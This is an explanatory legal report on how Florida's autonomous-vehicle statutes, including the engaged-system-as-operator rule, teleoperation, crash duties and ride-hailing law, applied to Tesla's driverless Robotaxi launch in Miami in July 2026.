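# Florida's autonomous-vehicle law and Tesla's July 2026 Robotaxi launch in Miami

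## The July 2026 launch and the laws that applied to it

Robotaxi is Tesla's ride-hailing service, and in most of the cities where it operates, software drives the cars. On Friday 3 July 2026 Tesla opened Robotaxi in part of the Miami area, its first location in Florida. The cars were Model Ys, a production model with a steering wheel and pedals, and no employee rode in them to watch the system or take over. Tesla did not use the Cybercab, the two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals that it designed for the service. The Cybercab did not begin carrying the public until 3 September, in Austin, according to *Tesla Cybercab* (Schock, 2026). Florida has allowed cars to travel its roads with no human driver since 2019, under statutes that treat the car's driving system as its legal driver.

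### The Florida service from July to December 2026

Tesla announced on X, "Robotaxi now available in Miami", according to a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *Tesla rolls out robotaxi service in Miami* (2026). The service area was west of downtown. In *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Miami*, Alvarez (2026) read Tesla's map as covering West Miami, the Fontainebleau area and Miami International Airport, from the edge of Doral south to the northern edge of Coral Gables. Refresh Miami (2026), a local technology news site, citing other reports, put the area at about 10 to 14 square miles.

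Sources disagree about whether the zone included the airport. Alvarez and Refresh Miami placed it inside, while Electrek's *Tesla maps a tiny Robotaxi zone in Miami* (2026) placed it outside. The disagreement may come partly from the difference between airport land and airport terminals. Even in December, when a much larger zone included the airport, Tesla was not yet picking up or dropping off at the terminals, according to Red Sidewalks' *Tesla says its driverless robotaxis now reach Miami Beach* (2026).

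Alvarez noted that on the day of the launch, Tesla had not said whether the cars would carry a safety monitor, an employee who rides along and can intervene. Riders' videos soon showed cars with no monitor, Engadget reported in *Tesla expands robotaxi service to small section of Miami*. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's self-driving programme, confirmed this, according to CleanTechnica's *How Many Tesla Robotaxis Are In Miami?* (2026). The strongest evidence is Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a filing with the federal securities regulator that lists Miami among the company's unsupervised locations.

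According to Tesla's support page, as Alvarez described it at the launch, riders paid a flat rate plus taxes and fees and saw an estimate in the app before confirming. The page listed hours of 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. Central Time, but Miami is on Eastern Time. Either the service ran from 7 a.m. to 3 a.m. locally or, as Alvarez suspected, Tesla had not yet updated a page written for Texas. Riders could not use the front-left seat.

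The opening fleet was probably tiny. The Road to Autonomy's *Tesla Unsupervised Robotaxi Miami Field Report* concluded that only two cars were in service on the first day, based on the licence plates the app showed during almost a dozen rides over two days. This is an outside estimate, but it fits the high-demand messages and cancellations described in the report. Two days after the launch, the report counted roughly a dozen Model Y robotaxis at a staging lot beside the airport, along with a couple of dozen Cybercabs with Florida plates. Tesla therefore had many more vehicles at hand than it was using, including the Cybercabs, which it would not put into public service anywhere for another two months.

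Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began carrying passengers in Miami before Tesla did. It opened to public riders there on 22 January 2026 with a 60-square-mile zone, according to Tesla North's *Waymo's Robotaxis Are Now Taking Public Rides in Miami* (2026).

Tampa and Orlando followed on Tuesday 21 July. Tesla again drew its zones around quieter neighbourhoods outside the city centres, Reuters reported in *Tesla's once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (The Standard, 2026). Orlando fares consisted of a $3.25 base fee plus a further charge, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Tesla expands driverless Robotaxi service to Orlando*. Tesla told investors that week that its cars had covered 380,000 miles without a monitor on board. Smart Cities Dive (2026) quoted Elluswamy as saying that the total covered six cities in two states, so Florida's share in July can only have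 been a small part of it.

In mid-November, Tesla expanded the Miami zone to about 50 square miles according to the trade publication EVwire, or about 59 according to a figure relayed by Red Sidewalks. On 7 December, Tesla roughly doubled the zone to about 125 square miles. The new zone included Miami Beach, across Biscayne Bay, and reached Hialeah, Sweetwater and South Miami. Red Sidewalks took these details from Not a Tesla App, a site that follows the company, and had not verified the map.

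No reliable count of the Florida fleet exists for December. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cited a crowd-sourced tracker that put the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles across all cities, the vast majority in Texas and Florida. Tesla planned to add the Cybercab in Miami on 10 December. Red Sidewalks reported that Tesla's training material for local police and fire crews allowed for up to 250 Cybercabs and 300 Model Ys in the city at that point. These are planned maximums, and Tesla may have put far fewer cars on the road.

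### Driver assistance and automated driving

Tesla sells private owners a package called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised). It can steer, brake and follow a route, but the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. Tesla states in a footnote to its quarterly update that the package needs active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". The robotaxis use a version of the same software with a similar name, so the two are easy to confuse. The important legal difference is whether the system is designed to rely on a human to complete the driving task.

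An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together can do all the real-time driving of a vehicle on a sustained basis. This includes steering, braking, and watching for and responding to hazards, but not choosing the destination. By Tesla's own description, FSD (Supervised) is not an ADS, because the driver must watch for hazards. Florida law defines a "fully autonomous vehicle" as one with an ADS designed to function without a human operator. The definition doesn't depend on the controls in the cabin, so a Model Y can meet it with its steering wheel still in place.

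"Unsupervised" is Tesla's term and is not defined in the Florida statutes. Here it means carrying riders with no employee in the car to watch the system or take over, though employees elsewhere may still be involved. The Road to Autonomy found that on nearly every trip its writers took, the car reported that it could not start the ride, and they had to contact a support agent before setting off. Tesla also uses the Robotaxi name in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it runs the service with FSD (Supervised) and a safety driver under a California passenger-carrier permit.

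An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, including roads, speeds, weather and times of day. The zone on Tesla's map instead shows where the company chooses to offer rides, which may be a much smaller area than the system could handle. A street inside the zone can also fall outside the domain temporarily, for example during a storm. The Road to Autonomy blamed one of its launch-day ride cancellations on lightning. It also described riding through deep floodwater in two places, where the car held its speed at about eight miles per hour. Passengers cannot tell whether the system's design domain includes deep water, which is a matter for Tesla's engineering documents.

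Because no human is there to take over, Florida requires a fully autonomous vehicle to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" when its driving system can no longer do the whole driving task. This is a reasonably safe state, such as being stopped with the hazard lights on. Not every unexplained stop is a minimal risk condition. When a piece of bark fell in front of one of the Miami cars in a parking lot, the car waited for four minutes and 45 seconds and then drove over it. Its driving system was slow to decide but had not failed.

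### Federal, state and local powers

American law divides the regulation of cars between levels of government, and federal law governs how they are designed and built. Under a 1966 act, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which are design and performance rules for new vehicles that cover matters such as brakes, lights, mirrors and crash protection. NHTSA does not approve models before they go on sale. Manufacturers declare that their own vehicles comply, a system known as self-certification, and the agency can later test vehicles, investigate defects and order recalls. Under a rule called preemption, a state may not enforce a different standard on any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard already covers.

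The July launch raised few problems under the federal vehicle standards. Tesla already built and certified the Model Y for human drivers, and leaving the driver's seat empty did not remove any equipment that the standards require. The Cybercab is a harder case because some of the standards were written for vehicles with controls that it lacks. In July, Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, told investors that the company was working with NHTSA on meeting those standards, Smart Cities Dive reported.

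States license drivers, register cars, set insurance requirements and write the rules of the road, and their courts hear most claims after a crash. It has therefore been mainly up to each state whether a car may travel on public streets with nobody at the wheel, and the rules vary considerably. Kothari attributed the concentration of Tesla's fleet in Texas and Florida to their lighter restrictions.

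Section 316.85 of the Florida Statutes bars local governments from imposing taxes, fees, for-hire vehicle rules or other requirements on automated driving systems and autonomous vehicles, so neither the City of Miami nor Miami-Dade County could have made Tesla apply for a local robotaxi licence. Airports and seaports may still charge autonomous-vehicle companies the kind of fees that similar services pay, and may decide where cars wait and pick up passengers.

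In July, Moravy explained the pace of the rollout to investors by saying that "regulatory situations are different city by city," The Standard reported. He was speaking of the whole country, and a company entering a new city does have local work to do, such as training fire crews and reaching an agreement with an airport. But the remark is misleading about the law in Florida, where the same state statutes applied in Miami, Tampa and Orlando, and no city council had a vote on whether the cars could run.

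### Florida's statutes, 2012 to 2026

Florida reached this position in three steps. The first was a 2012 law that treated driverless technology as something for manufacturers to test. Section 316.86 of the Florida Statutes (2012), whose heading began *Operation of vehicles equipped with autonomous technology on roads for testing purposes*, required a human operator in the car during tests on public roads, able to monitor it and intervene. Before testing, the company also had to submit $5 million of insurance, or an equivalent bond or proof of self-insurance, to the state's motor vehicle department. In 2016 the Legislature dropped both conditions. The law firm Fisher Phillips explained in *Florida Law Creates Opportunity for AVs in the Sunshine State* (2018) that the operator could now be outside the vehicle, provided that the system could alert that person to a failure and the person could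 stop the car remotely. The third step was House Bill 311, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed on 13 June 2019 and which took effect on 1 July as chapter 2019-101 of the Laws of Florida. The Florida Governor's Office presented it as a measure that removed barriers and set up a statewide framework. Its main legal change was to end the need for a licensed human operator in a fully autonomous vehicle and make the automated driving system, when engaged, the vehicle's operator for the purposes of the state's traffic chapter.

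Under the 2012 testing rules, the Miami service would have been unlawful with nobody in the car. Under the 2016 rules, as Fisher Phillips described them, Tesla would have needed a person standing by for each vehicle, ready to receive an alert and stop it. Since 2019, Florida law has not required a remote employee to act as the operator, though Tesla may still choose to employ remote staff.

The 2019 act did not create a separate code for driverless cars. It amended existing chapters of the Florida Statutes, and the rules for a service like Robotaxi are spread across four of them:

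- Chapter 316, on traffic, contains the definitions (section 316.003) and the rules on operation and local preemption (section 316.85).
- Chapter 319, on vehicle titles, sets out what an autonomous vehicle must be able to do, including reaching a minimal risk condition (section 319.145).
- Chapter 322, on driver licences, exempts a fully autonomous vehicle running without a human operator (section 322.015).
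- Chapter 627, on insurance, contains the law on app-based ride services (section 627.748) and the coverage rules for driverless ones (section 627.749).

These sections were the legal framework for Tesla's first Miami rides on 3 July 2026, unless the Legislature had amended them since 2019. Its most recent chance to do so was the 2026 session. Florida acts often take effect on 1 July, so an amendment from that session could have come into force two days before the launch. Press coverage of the launch mentioned no such change, but that is only weak evidence that there was none. The 2026 session laws are the authority on whether the sections were amended that year.

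## Who counts as the driver under Florida law

Whether an empty robotaxi has a driver in Florida depends on a rule in section 316.85 of the Florida Statutes and the definitions it uses from section 316.003(3). The rule has kept its 2019 wording, but the Legislature changed one of the definitions in 2025. The change affects people who assist driverless cars remotely.

### The definitions

The current text, in the Florida Senate's *Definitions* (2025), defines the "dynamic driving task" as "all of the real-time operational and tactical functions required to operate a vehicle" on the road, excluding strategic functions such as scheduling a trip. An automated driving system must be "collectively capable of performing the entire dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis, even if only within a particular operational design domain. Any vehicle with such a system is an autonomous vehicle, and it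 is fully autonomous if the system is "designed to function without a human operator".

"Fully autonomous" means that a car needs no human driver, so a car that never leaves a few square miles of Miami can qualify.

Florida took most of this vocabulary from SAE International, an engineering association whose standard J3016 grades automation from level 0, where the human does everything, to level 5, where the system can drive under any conditions a human could. Legislative staff found in the Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2019) that Florida's definition of an automated driving system matches SAE's, except that SAE expressly reserves the term for levels 3, 4 and 5. "Fully autonomous vehicle" is not an SAE term. At level 3 the system drives but a human must take over on request, so a level 3 car would be autonomous in Florida but not fully autonomous. A robotaxi has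 to reach level 4, where the system needs no human as long as it stays within the conditions it was designed for. FSD (Supervised), as Tesla describes it, fits level 2, where the human watches the road throughout.

Under the general definitions in Florida's traffic chapter, an operator is "any person who is in actual physical control of a motor vehicle" on the highway, and the definition of a driver is almost the same. A person can be a human being, a firm or a corporation. Software is none of these, so without a special rule an empty car would have had no operator.

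### The engaged system as operator

That special rule is in section 316.85, *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024). Under subsection (1), a fully autonomous vehicle does not need a licensed human operator, even if another law would require one. Subsection (2) allows such a vehicle to operate in Florida with or without a human operator inside. Under subsection (3)(a), "the automated driving system, when engaged, shall be deemed to be the operator", regardless of who is in the car. In law, deeming something true means treating it as true for a stated purpose, even if it is not.

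The rule that treats the automated driving system as the operator applies only within chapter 316, the traffic chapter, and only while the system is engaged, unless "the context otherwise requires". It covers every autonomous vehicle, including one that still needs a human on standby, while the two subsections before it cover only fully autonomous vehicles. Only those may run without a licensed human. Subsection (3)(b) applies beyond chapter 316. Unless another law provides otherwise, nobody may interpret Florida's traffic or motor vehicle laws as preventing the system from being the operator, or as requiring a licensed human to operate a fully autonomous vehicle.

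Driver licences come under a separate chapter of Florida law, chapter 322. Under section 322.015 (Florida Senate, *Exemption*, 2025), none of that chapter applies when a fully autonomous vehicle operates with its system engaged and without a human operator. If an employee takes the wheel, the chapter applies again and that employee needs a licence. The section does not require the software to pass a driving test instead.

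Before July 2019, the operator was always a person. The older version of section 316.85, in the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2017), let anyone with a valid driver licence use an autonomous vehicle in autonomous mode. It defined the operator as the person who "causes the vehicle's autonomous technology to engage", whether or not that person was in the car.

That test would have given awkward results for a robotaxi. The operator might have been the passenger who started the trip, who may not have a licence, or a support agent who cleared the car to set off. It might even have been Tesla, since a corporation is a person under the traffic chapter, though it cannot hold a driver licence. The Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to autonomous vehicles* (2019) shows that House Bill 311 struck out the words about the person and put the engaged system in their place,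 so the Legislature never had to decide which human was driving an empty car.

House Bill 1469, the Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to autonomous vehicle safety* (2026), would have barred autonomous vehicles from carrying passengers or goods for hire unless a licensed human operator was physically present to monitor the vehicle and take over if necessary. It would have taken effect on 1 July 2026, two days before Tesla's first Miami rides, which would have violated it. The bill died in a House subcommittee on 13 March, according to LobbyTools' *Bill Summary* (2026).

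### Whether Tesla's Model Y was a fully autonomous vehicle

The deeming rule alone did not allow Tesla to send out empty cars. The cars also had to be fully autonomous vehicles, because the permission to run without a licensed human and the exemption from the licence chapter apply to nothing else. The argument that they qualified has four premises:

1. Each car had hardware and software that together steered, braked and responded to traffic, which is the entire dynamic driving task.
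2. The system did this on a sustained basis, for whole trips.
3. The small size of the service area does not matter, because a system limited to a particular domain still meets the definition.
4. Tesla designed the system to function without a human operator.

If all four are true, each car was a fully autonomous vehicle and could lawfully run with nobody at the wheel, provided Tesla met the other conditions in Florida law.

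Good evidence supports the premises about driving. The cars carried riders on whole trips with no employee on board, and remote staff could not have been driving for most of those trips, because Tesla lets them drive only at very low speeds. The point about the service area follows directly from the text of the statute.

The premise about design is the weak one, because section 316.003(3) contains no test for what a system is "designed" to do. It sets no minimum performance and assigns no official to decide. NHTSA does not approve driving systems before they go on the road either. In practice, Tesla decided whether its own cars qualified, and anyone who disagreed would have had to challenge that decision afterwards.

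A challenger could point out that drivers of privately owned Model Ys must supervise a version of the same software. If Tesla does not trust the software to drive a customer's car unsupervised, the challenger could argue, then removing the employee from a Miami car changed how Tesla used the system without changing what Tesla had designed it to do. The remote staff would strengthen the argument that Tesla designed the system to function with human help, even if that help now comes from outside the car. Tesla built in a way for people to take control when other measures fail, and agents had to help start nearly every trip that The Road to Autonomy described.

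Tesla would have good answers. The definition applies to a vehicle and the system in it, not to a model line, so one Model Y can meet it while another with different software does not. The phrase "human operator" also covers only a person in actual physical control, which excludes a support agent who clears a car to set off. The strongest answer is section 316.85(5), which refers to "a fully autonomous vehicle equipped with a teleoperation system". The Legislature must therefore have thought that a car could have equipment for remote driving and still be fully autonomous.

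Tesla has the stronger argument under the statute's text. A system can be designed to work without a human and still perform badly, so the car that waited behind a piece of bark did not fall outside the definition for that reason. Tesla's position would be weaker if its engineering documents showed that remote takeover was the system's normal response to failure, because the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

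If a court found the Miami cars to be autonomous but not fully autonomous, the engaged system would still be their operator under the traffic chapter. But section 319.145 would then require a means of alerting a licensed human physically present in the car, and an empty car would have no such person. Tesla would have to rely on the separate rule for teleoperation, which applies only while the teleoperation system is engaged.

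### Employees in the passenger seat

Hawkins (2026) noted in *Robotaxi companies won't say how often remote operators intervene* that Tesla has placed staff in the front passenger seat in Austin. In Florida, merely watching would not make such an employee the operator, because the engaged system is the operator regardless of who is present, and a person who only watches is not in physical control.

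Who counts as the operator is less clear if the employee can stop the car with a button. Pressing it ends the trip, but the employee doesn't steer, and the system may stay engaged while the car pulls over. The law is better read as treating the system as the operator until someone takes over the driving. An employee who moves into the driver's seat and drives away becomes the operator and needs a licence.

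A monitor's presence does not change the system's design, but it could be evidence about that design. A company that never runs its cars without a monitor will find it harder to show that it designed them to function without a human.

### Remote staff who advise and remote staff who drive

Most of what the public knows about Tesla's remote staff comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. In February 2026 he wrote to seven companies, including Tesla and Waymo, about the people who assist their cars remotely. His office reported the results in *Remote Backseat Operators* (2026).

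Tesla replied on 26 March that its remote staff may "temporarily assume direct vehicle control" in rare cases, after every other measure has failed, according to the letter quoted in Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less and cannot drive it faster than 10, according to TechSpot's *Tesla admits remote humans can sometimes take control*. The other six companies told Markey that their remote workers never drive, eWeek's *Not So Autonomous* reported. Tesla's letter predates the Miami launch by more than three months and describes its robotaxis in general. "Rare" is Tesla's word, and the title of Hawkins' article indicates that the companies would not give figures for how often their remote staff step in.

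Florida law distinguishes advising a car from driving it, and a 2025 amendment made the distinction clearer. The 2019 act listed the strategic functions outside the driving task as "trip scheduling and selection of destinations and waypoints". The current definition adds the "provision of event-based information, advice, instruction, or revised goals". Senate Bill 462, the Florida Senate's *An act relating to transportation* (2025), made the change. It became law on 19 June 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Transportation* (2025). A remote worker who tells a stuck car that it may pass a parked lorry on the left is now giving advice, and the system that carries it out is still doing the entire driving task.

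The amendment leaves it unclear whether advisers count as remote human operators. Section 316.003(96) defines a teleoperation system as equipment that lets a remote human operator "supervise or perform aspects of" the driving task. That operator is someone outside the vehicle who "engages or monitors" it, and must be physically in the United States with a driver licence from a US jurisdiction. An adviser who watches a car's cameras and sends it suggestions does none of the driving, but arguably monitors the vehicle.

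This point matters more to Waymo than to Tesla. Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, and about half of its agents are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If Florida counted these agents as remote human operators, those in the Philippines could not lawfully assist a car in Miami. The better reading is that they are advisers, because a worker who can only answer the car's questions is not supervising the driving task, though the word "monitors" leaves room for dispute.

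When a remote worker actually drives, subsection (5) of section 316.85 applies. It allows a vehicle that meets the requirements of section 319.145 to run with nobody on board while its teleoperation system is engaged. Subsection (5) does not identify the operator in that case, so the general definitions apply. If the automated driving system is no longer engaged, the deeming rule no longer applies, and the remote worker is the person in actual physical control. The licence exemption also ends, because it too depends on an engaged system. A Tesla employee who remotely moves a stranded car at walking pace is therefore probably its legal operator for those few moments. Tesla keeps its remote operators in the United States, according to eWeek, so their location is not a problem under Florida law.

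Tesla's system might stay partly active during a takeover, for example to brake for a pedestrian. The statute does not define "engaged", so a court would then have to decide whether the software or the employee was operating the car.

### Owners who use supervised software

An owner driving with FSD (Supervised) is the operator, just as in a conventional car. The deeming rule does not apply because FSD (Supervised), as Tesla describes it, is not an automated driving system.

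An owner with a speeding ticket might argue the opposite, because the definition depends on what the hardware and software are "capable" of, and a closely related version drives the same model around Miami with nobody inside. Until 2019, the statute addressed this directly by excluding driver-assistance features, such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, unless they enabled the vehicle to drive without active control or monitoring by a human. House Bill 311 deleted that passage.

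The answer now depends on the word "entire". Watching for hazards is part of the driving task, and Tesla leaves that part to the owner, so the software does not perform the entire task. A court would probably accept this reading, because the opposite one would excuse owners from watching software that Tesla tells them to watch.

### Crash duties, unattended cars and screens

Some traffic duties make no sense for an empty car. Under section 316.062, in the Florida Senate's *Duty to give information and render aid* (2024), a driver has duties after a crash that injures someone or damages an attended vehicle or other attended property. The driver must give a name, address and registration number, show a licence on request, and give injured people reasonable help, including arranging to take them to a doctor. Failing to do so is a noncriminal infraction.

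Subsection (5) lifts all of them for a fully autonomous vehicle with its system engaged if the vehicle's owner, or someone acting for the owner, promptly reports the crash to a law enforcement agency, or if the vehicle "has the capability of alerting a law enforcement agency to the crash". Section 316.063(4) repeats the exemption for collisions with unattended vehicles and property, where a driver would normally have to stop, find the owner or leave a note, and notify the police. Section 316.065(5) repeats it for the duty in section 316.065(1) to notify law enforcement immediately of a crash that causes injury, death or at least $500 of damage.

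The capability condition is weak as written because it requires the car to be able to send an alert, but not to send one. A robotaxi with a working alert function that failed to report a particular crash would still meet the literal wording, even if Tesla did not call the police either. A court might read the condition as covering only cars that use the function, but the Legislature could easily have written that and did not. The exemption also removes the duty to help without replacing it, so an injured cyclist has no right under section 316.062 to assistance from the car, its passengers or the company.

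House Bill 311 did not amend the more serious duty in section 316.027, which requires a driver to stop at the scene of a crash that injures or kills someone. That section refers to the "driver", while the deeming rule makes the system the "operator". The two definitions are so close that a court would probably treat them alike here, but the statute does not state that the engaged system is the driver. If a robotaxi left the scene of an injury, that difference in wording would raise the question of whether the duty to stop applied to the system.

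The law leaves another gap for remote driving. Subsection (5) of section 316.85 treats a vehicle under teleoperation as fully autonomous for the crash exemptions, but each exemption also requires an engaged automated driving system. If a Tesla employee is driving remotely with the system off and the car hits and injures someone, the exemption, read literally, does not apply. The employee, who may be hundreds of miles away, must then show a licence and help the injured person. A court could avoid this result by reading subsection (5) as extending the exemptions to teleoperation itself. Tesla's 10-mile-per-hour cap makes a serious crash of this kind less likely.

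The rule on unattended cars was simpler to adapt. Section 316.1975 requires a driver leaving a vehicle to stop the engine, lock the ignition and remove the key, and on a slope also to set the brake and turn the front wheels. An empty robotaxi waiting at the kerb for its next passenger could break these rules, so subsection (3) exempts fully autonomous vehicles with their driving systems engaged.

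Section 316.303 bans moving video entertainment that is visible from the driver's seat while the vehicle is moving, unless the automated driving system is engaged, so a passenger in a robotaxi may watch a film on the central screen. The texting ban in section 316.305 has a similar exception for a motor vehicle operator who is "operating an autonomous vehicle" with the system engaged. This wording is awkward under the deeming rule, which treats the software, not the person, as the operator. It makes sense only if "operator" here means the human, and this may be the kind of context that the deeming rule exempts. Neither exception applies to an owner using FSD (Supervised), who may not text at the wheel or play a film within view of the driver's seat.

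### Who receives a traffic ticket

If an engaged automated driving system runs a red light, the system is the operator under section 316.85. But software cannot pay a fine or appear in court, and neither section 316.003 nor section 316.85 names a person who must accept the citation in its place.

Florida law makes the driving software the operator, not the company behind it, so this rule does not establish that the company gets the ticket. Guessing Headlights' *Driverless Waymo Pulled Over in Miami* drew that common conclusion from the rule, relying on an explainer by the Arizona broadcaster KJZZ.

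A better argument for citing the company starts with the definition of "person," which includes corporations. Traffic laws have no force against driverless cars unless someone answers for the operator's conduct, and the company that runs the system is the obvious candidate. But an earlier version of the statute made a person the operator, and the Legislature deliberately removed that language. A company contesting a fine could reasonably object that no provision makes it liable for the software's violation.

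The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2019) for the companion to House Bill 311 says that responsibility would fall on the driving system, "potentially including the owner, manufacturer, or seller". This passage is about legal liability in general and does not specify who would receive a traffic ticket. The gap may matter little in Miami, because Tesla made the cars, runs the network and presumably owns the fleet. It would matter more if private owners put their own cars on a robotaxi network.

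According to Hoodline's *Miami Cop Pulls Over Empty Waymo Taxi While Rider Keeps Camera Rolling* (2026), a Miami police officer pulled over a driverless Waymo in April 2026 while a passenger filmed inside. The authorities reported no citation, so the stop did not settle who counts as the driver.

Other places have worked out procedures. In Austin, the citation goes to the registered owner, and an officer must complete a sworn affidavit and submit it to the municipal court. Police there had issued only six such citations for moving violations, Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026) reported in June. California formerly allowed officers to cite only human drivers for moving violations, which is why police in San Bruno could not ticket a Waymo that they saw make an apparently illegal U-turn, according to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*.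 Since 1 July 2026 California officers have been able to issue notices of noncompliance for driverless cars, as The Ticket Clinic's *California Will Soon Start Ticketing Driverless Cars After Breaking Traffic Laws* (2026) explained. House Bill 311 created no such procedure in Florida. Florida is not unusual in this, since states were still working out how to punish driverless-car companies in September, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*

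Camera enforcement largely avoids the question of who the driver is. A red-light camera in Florida photographs the licence plate, and the notice goes to the registered owner. For a violation that an officer sees, the statutes do not settle who should receive the ticket. Florida can add points to a human driver's licence and eventually suspend it, but Tesla would not face that penalty even if it accepted such a ticket, because those powers are in chapter 322, which does not apply to an empty robotaxi with its system engaged.

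## How Florida's ride-hailing law applies to a service without drivers

Florida's traffic law treats the engaged driving system as the operator of a car without a human driver. A separate law, section 627.748 of the state's insurance chapter, regulates app-based rides. The Legislature wrote it in 2017 for companies such as Uber and Lyft, which the statute calls transportation network companies (TNCs), and nearly all the duties it imposes presuppose a human driver. In 2019 the Legislature added a subsection to the traffic chapter that applies most of section 627.748 to driverless cars.

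### On-demand autonomous vehicle networks

Florida's legal term for a service like Robotaxi is an "on-demand autonomous vehicle network". Section 316.003(52), as published by the Florida Senate, covers any passenger network that uses an app or "other digital means" to connect passengers to fully autonomous vehicles. The definition applies regardless of who owns the cars, whether the network charges for rides, or whether it also offers other vehicles. Uber plans to deploy robotaxis in Miami with the carmaker Rivian in 2028, according to Refresh Miami's *Welcome Tesla, its robotaxis are rolling in Miami*. If Uber put them in the same app as its human drivers, it would be both a transportation network company (TNC) and an on-demand autonomous vehicle network.

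Robotaxi meets the definition as long as its cars are fully autonomous vehicles, which they probably are.

In the Florida Senate's text, section 316.85(4) requires an on-demand network to follow the state laws "governing the operation of" transportation network companies and their vehicles. While a fully autonomous vehicle is logged on to the network with its automated driving system engaged, it is exempt from any provision of the ride-hailing law, section 627.748, that "reasonably applies only to a human driver". It must also meet separate insurance requirements in section 627.749.

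The word "reasonably" is important because section 627.748 mentions drivers almost everywhere. Even the company's duty to send a receipt is performed "on behalf of the TNC driver". Whether a duty still makes sense with nobody at the wheel is a better test than whether it mentions a driver. If a mention were enough to remove a duty, very few duties would remain, and the first half of section 316.85(4) would have almost no effect.

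The Legislature did not list the provisions that fail this test, and neither section requires an agency to do so. The Florida Senate's 2019 staff analysis of the bill, which does not bind courts, gives a partial list of provisions that pass the test: the in-state agent, the licence plate number, fare disclosures, insurance, ride records and reports to the Department of Financial Services.

### Which duties apply without a driver

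The table sorts the main duties in section 627.748, using the text in the Florida Senate's *Transportation network companies* (2024). The right-hand column is an interpretation of the statute, not an official position, except for the items on the staff list.

| Subsection | Duty or rule | Robotaxi with no driver |
|---|---|---|
| (3) | Keep an agent in Florida who can accept court papers | Applies |
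| (4) | Disclose the fare, or the method of calculating it, before the ride | Applies |
| (5) | Show the car's licence plate number in the app | Applies |
| (5) | Show the driver's photograph in the app | Falls away |
| (6) | Send an electronic receipt | Applies |
| (8)(a) | Tell drivers in writing what the company's insurance covers | Falls away |
| (8)(d) | Give log-on and log-off times after a crash | Unclear |
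| (9) | Conditions for treating drivers as independent contractors | Falls away |
| (10) | Zero-tolerance policy on drivers' use of drugs and alcohol | Falls away |
| (11) | Limits on digital advertising on the roof | Probably applies |
| (12)(a)–(d) | Driver applications, background checks and driving histories | Falls away |
| (12)(e)–(f) | Accountant's report every two years | Unclear |
| (13)(a)–(b) | No street hails and no paid rides outside the app | Unclear |
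| (13)(c) | No altered app data for enforcement officials | Applies |
| (14)(a) | Adopt a nondiscrimination policy | Applies |
| (14)(c)–(d) | Drivers must obey discrimination and service-animal laws | Unclear |
| (14)(e) | No extra charge because of a rider's physical disability | Applies |
| (15)(a) | Keep each ride record for at least a year | Applies |
| (15)(b) | Keep driver records for a year after the driver leaves | Falls away |

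The ban on altered app data is easy to apply to Tesla. It would bar the company from avoiding an inspection by showing an enforcement official a map with no cars on it.

Driver screening is the largest group of duties that do not apply to a service without drivers. Before a TNC lets a person accept rides, it must search a national criminal database and the national sex offender website, and it must repeat the check every three years. It must also review the applicant's driving history and reject anyone with more than three moving violations in the previous three years. Section 627.748 has no equivalent for software, so it sets no limit on the violations a driving system may have accumulated before it carries its first passenger.

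Tesla makes a similar distinction in its policies. Its *FSD Supervised Rideshare Non Discrimination Zero Tolerance Policy* bans drug and alcohol use in the ride service with human drivers and requires those drivers to take tests. A driverless service needs no such rules for drivers, but Tesla still forbids passengers to drink alcohol or use drugs on board.

Most of the unclear entries are unclear because section 316.85(4) removes duties that make sense only for a human driver but does not transfer a driver's other duties to the company.

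The most practical example is subsection (14)(d), which requires the TNC driver to comply with the laws on accommodating service animals. Riders with guide dogs need the same accommodation in a driverless car, so the duty arguably survives, but the statute does not assign it to anyone else. Tesla's *Robotaxi Service Animal Policy* opens by welcoming "small Service Animals", while its *Robotaxi Rider Rules* allow disabled riders to bring service animals and give no size limit. If a car could not take a rider with a large dog, the rider would have trouble relying on subsection (14)(d) against Tesla. Other disability laws may apply to the company directly and would probably give the rider a better claim.

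There is a stronger case that the log-on rule still applies without a driver. After a crash, a TNC must tell the people directly involved, if they ask, exactly when the driver logged on and off during the 12 hours before and the 12 hours after. Although the rule refers to the driver's log-on times, section 316.85(4) describes a vehicle as "logged on" to a network. The insurance rules for driverless services depend on that status, so an injured person has the same reason to ask for log-on times after a robotaxi crash as after an Uber crash.

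The rules on street hails and roof advertising matter less. The ban on accepting street hails applies only to a "TNC driver," so it may not bind Tesla, but riders summon a Robotaxi through the app anyway. The advertising rules let a driver arrange for a roof screen of up to 20 by 54 inches. They have no provision for a company that puts screens on its own fleet, but the limits on size, lighting and content concern the device, so they would make sense on a driverless car.

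Remote driving creates a smaller gap. The exception from driver-only provisions applies only while the automated driving system is engaged. If a Tesla employee remotely takes over a stranded car with a passenger inside and the system disengages, the rules on background checks and photographs could, read literally, apply again. They would bind Tesla only if the employee counted as a TNC driver, meaning an individual who receives connections to potential riders and uses the vehicle to provide rides for pay. A support worker who moves a car a few yards does not receive ride requests, so probably falls outside that definition.

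### A network company that owns its cars

Robotaxi does not meet the statute's definition of a transportation network company (TNC). The definition covers an entity that uses an app "to connect a rider to a TNC driver", and a TNC driver must be "an individual". A TNC vehicle is one that such a driver uses and owns, leases or has permission to use. The rule that makes an engaged automated driving system the operator does not change this, because it applies only to the traffic chapter.

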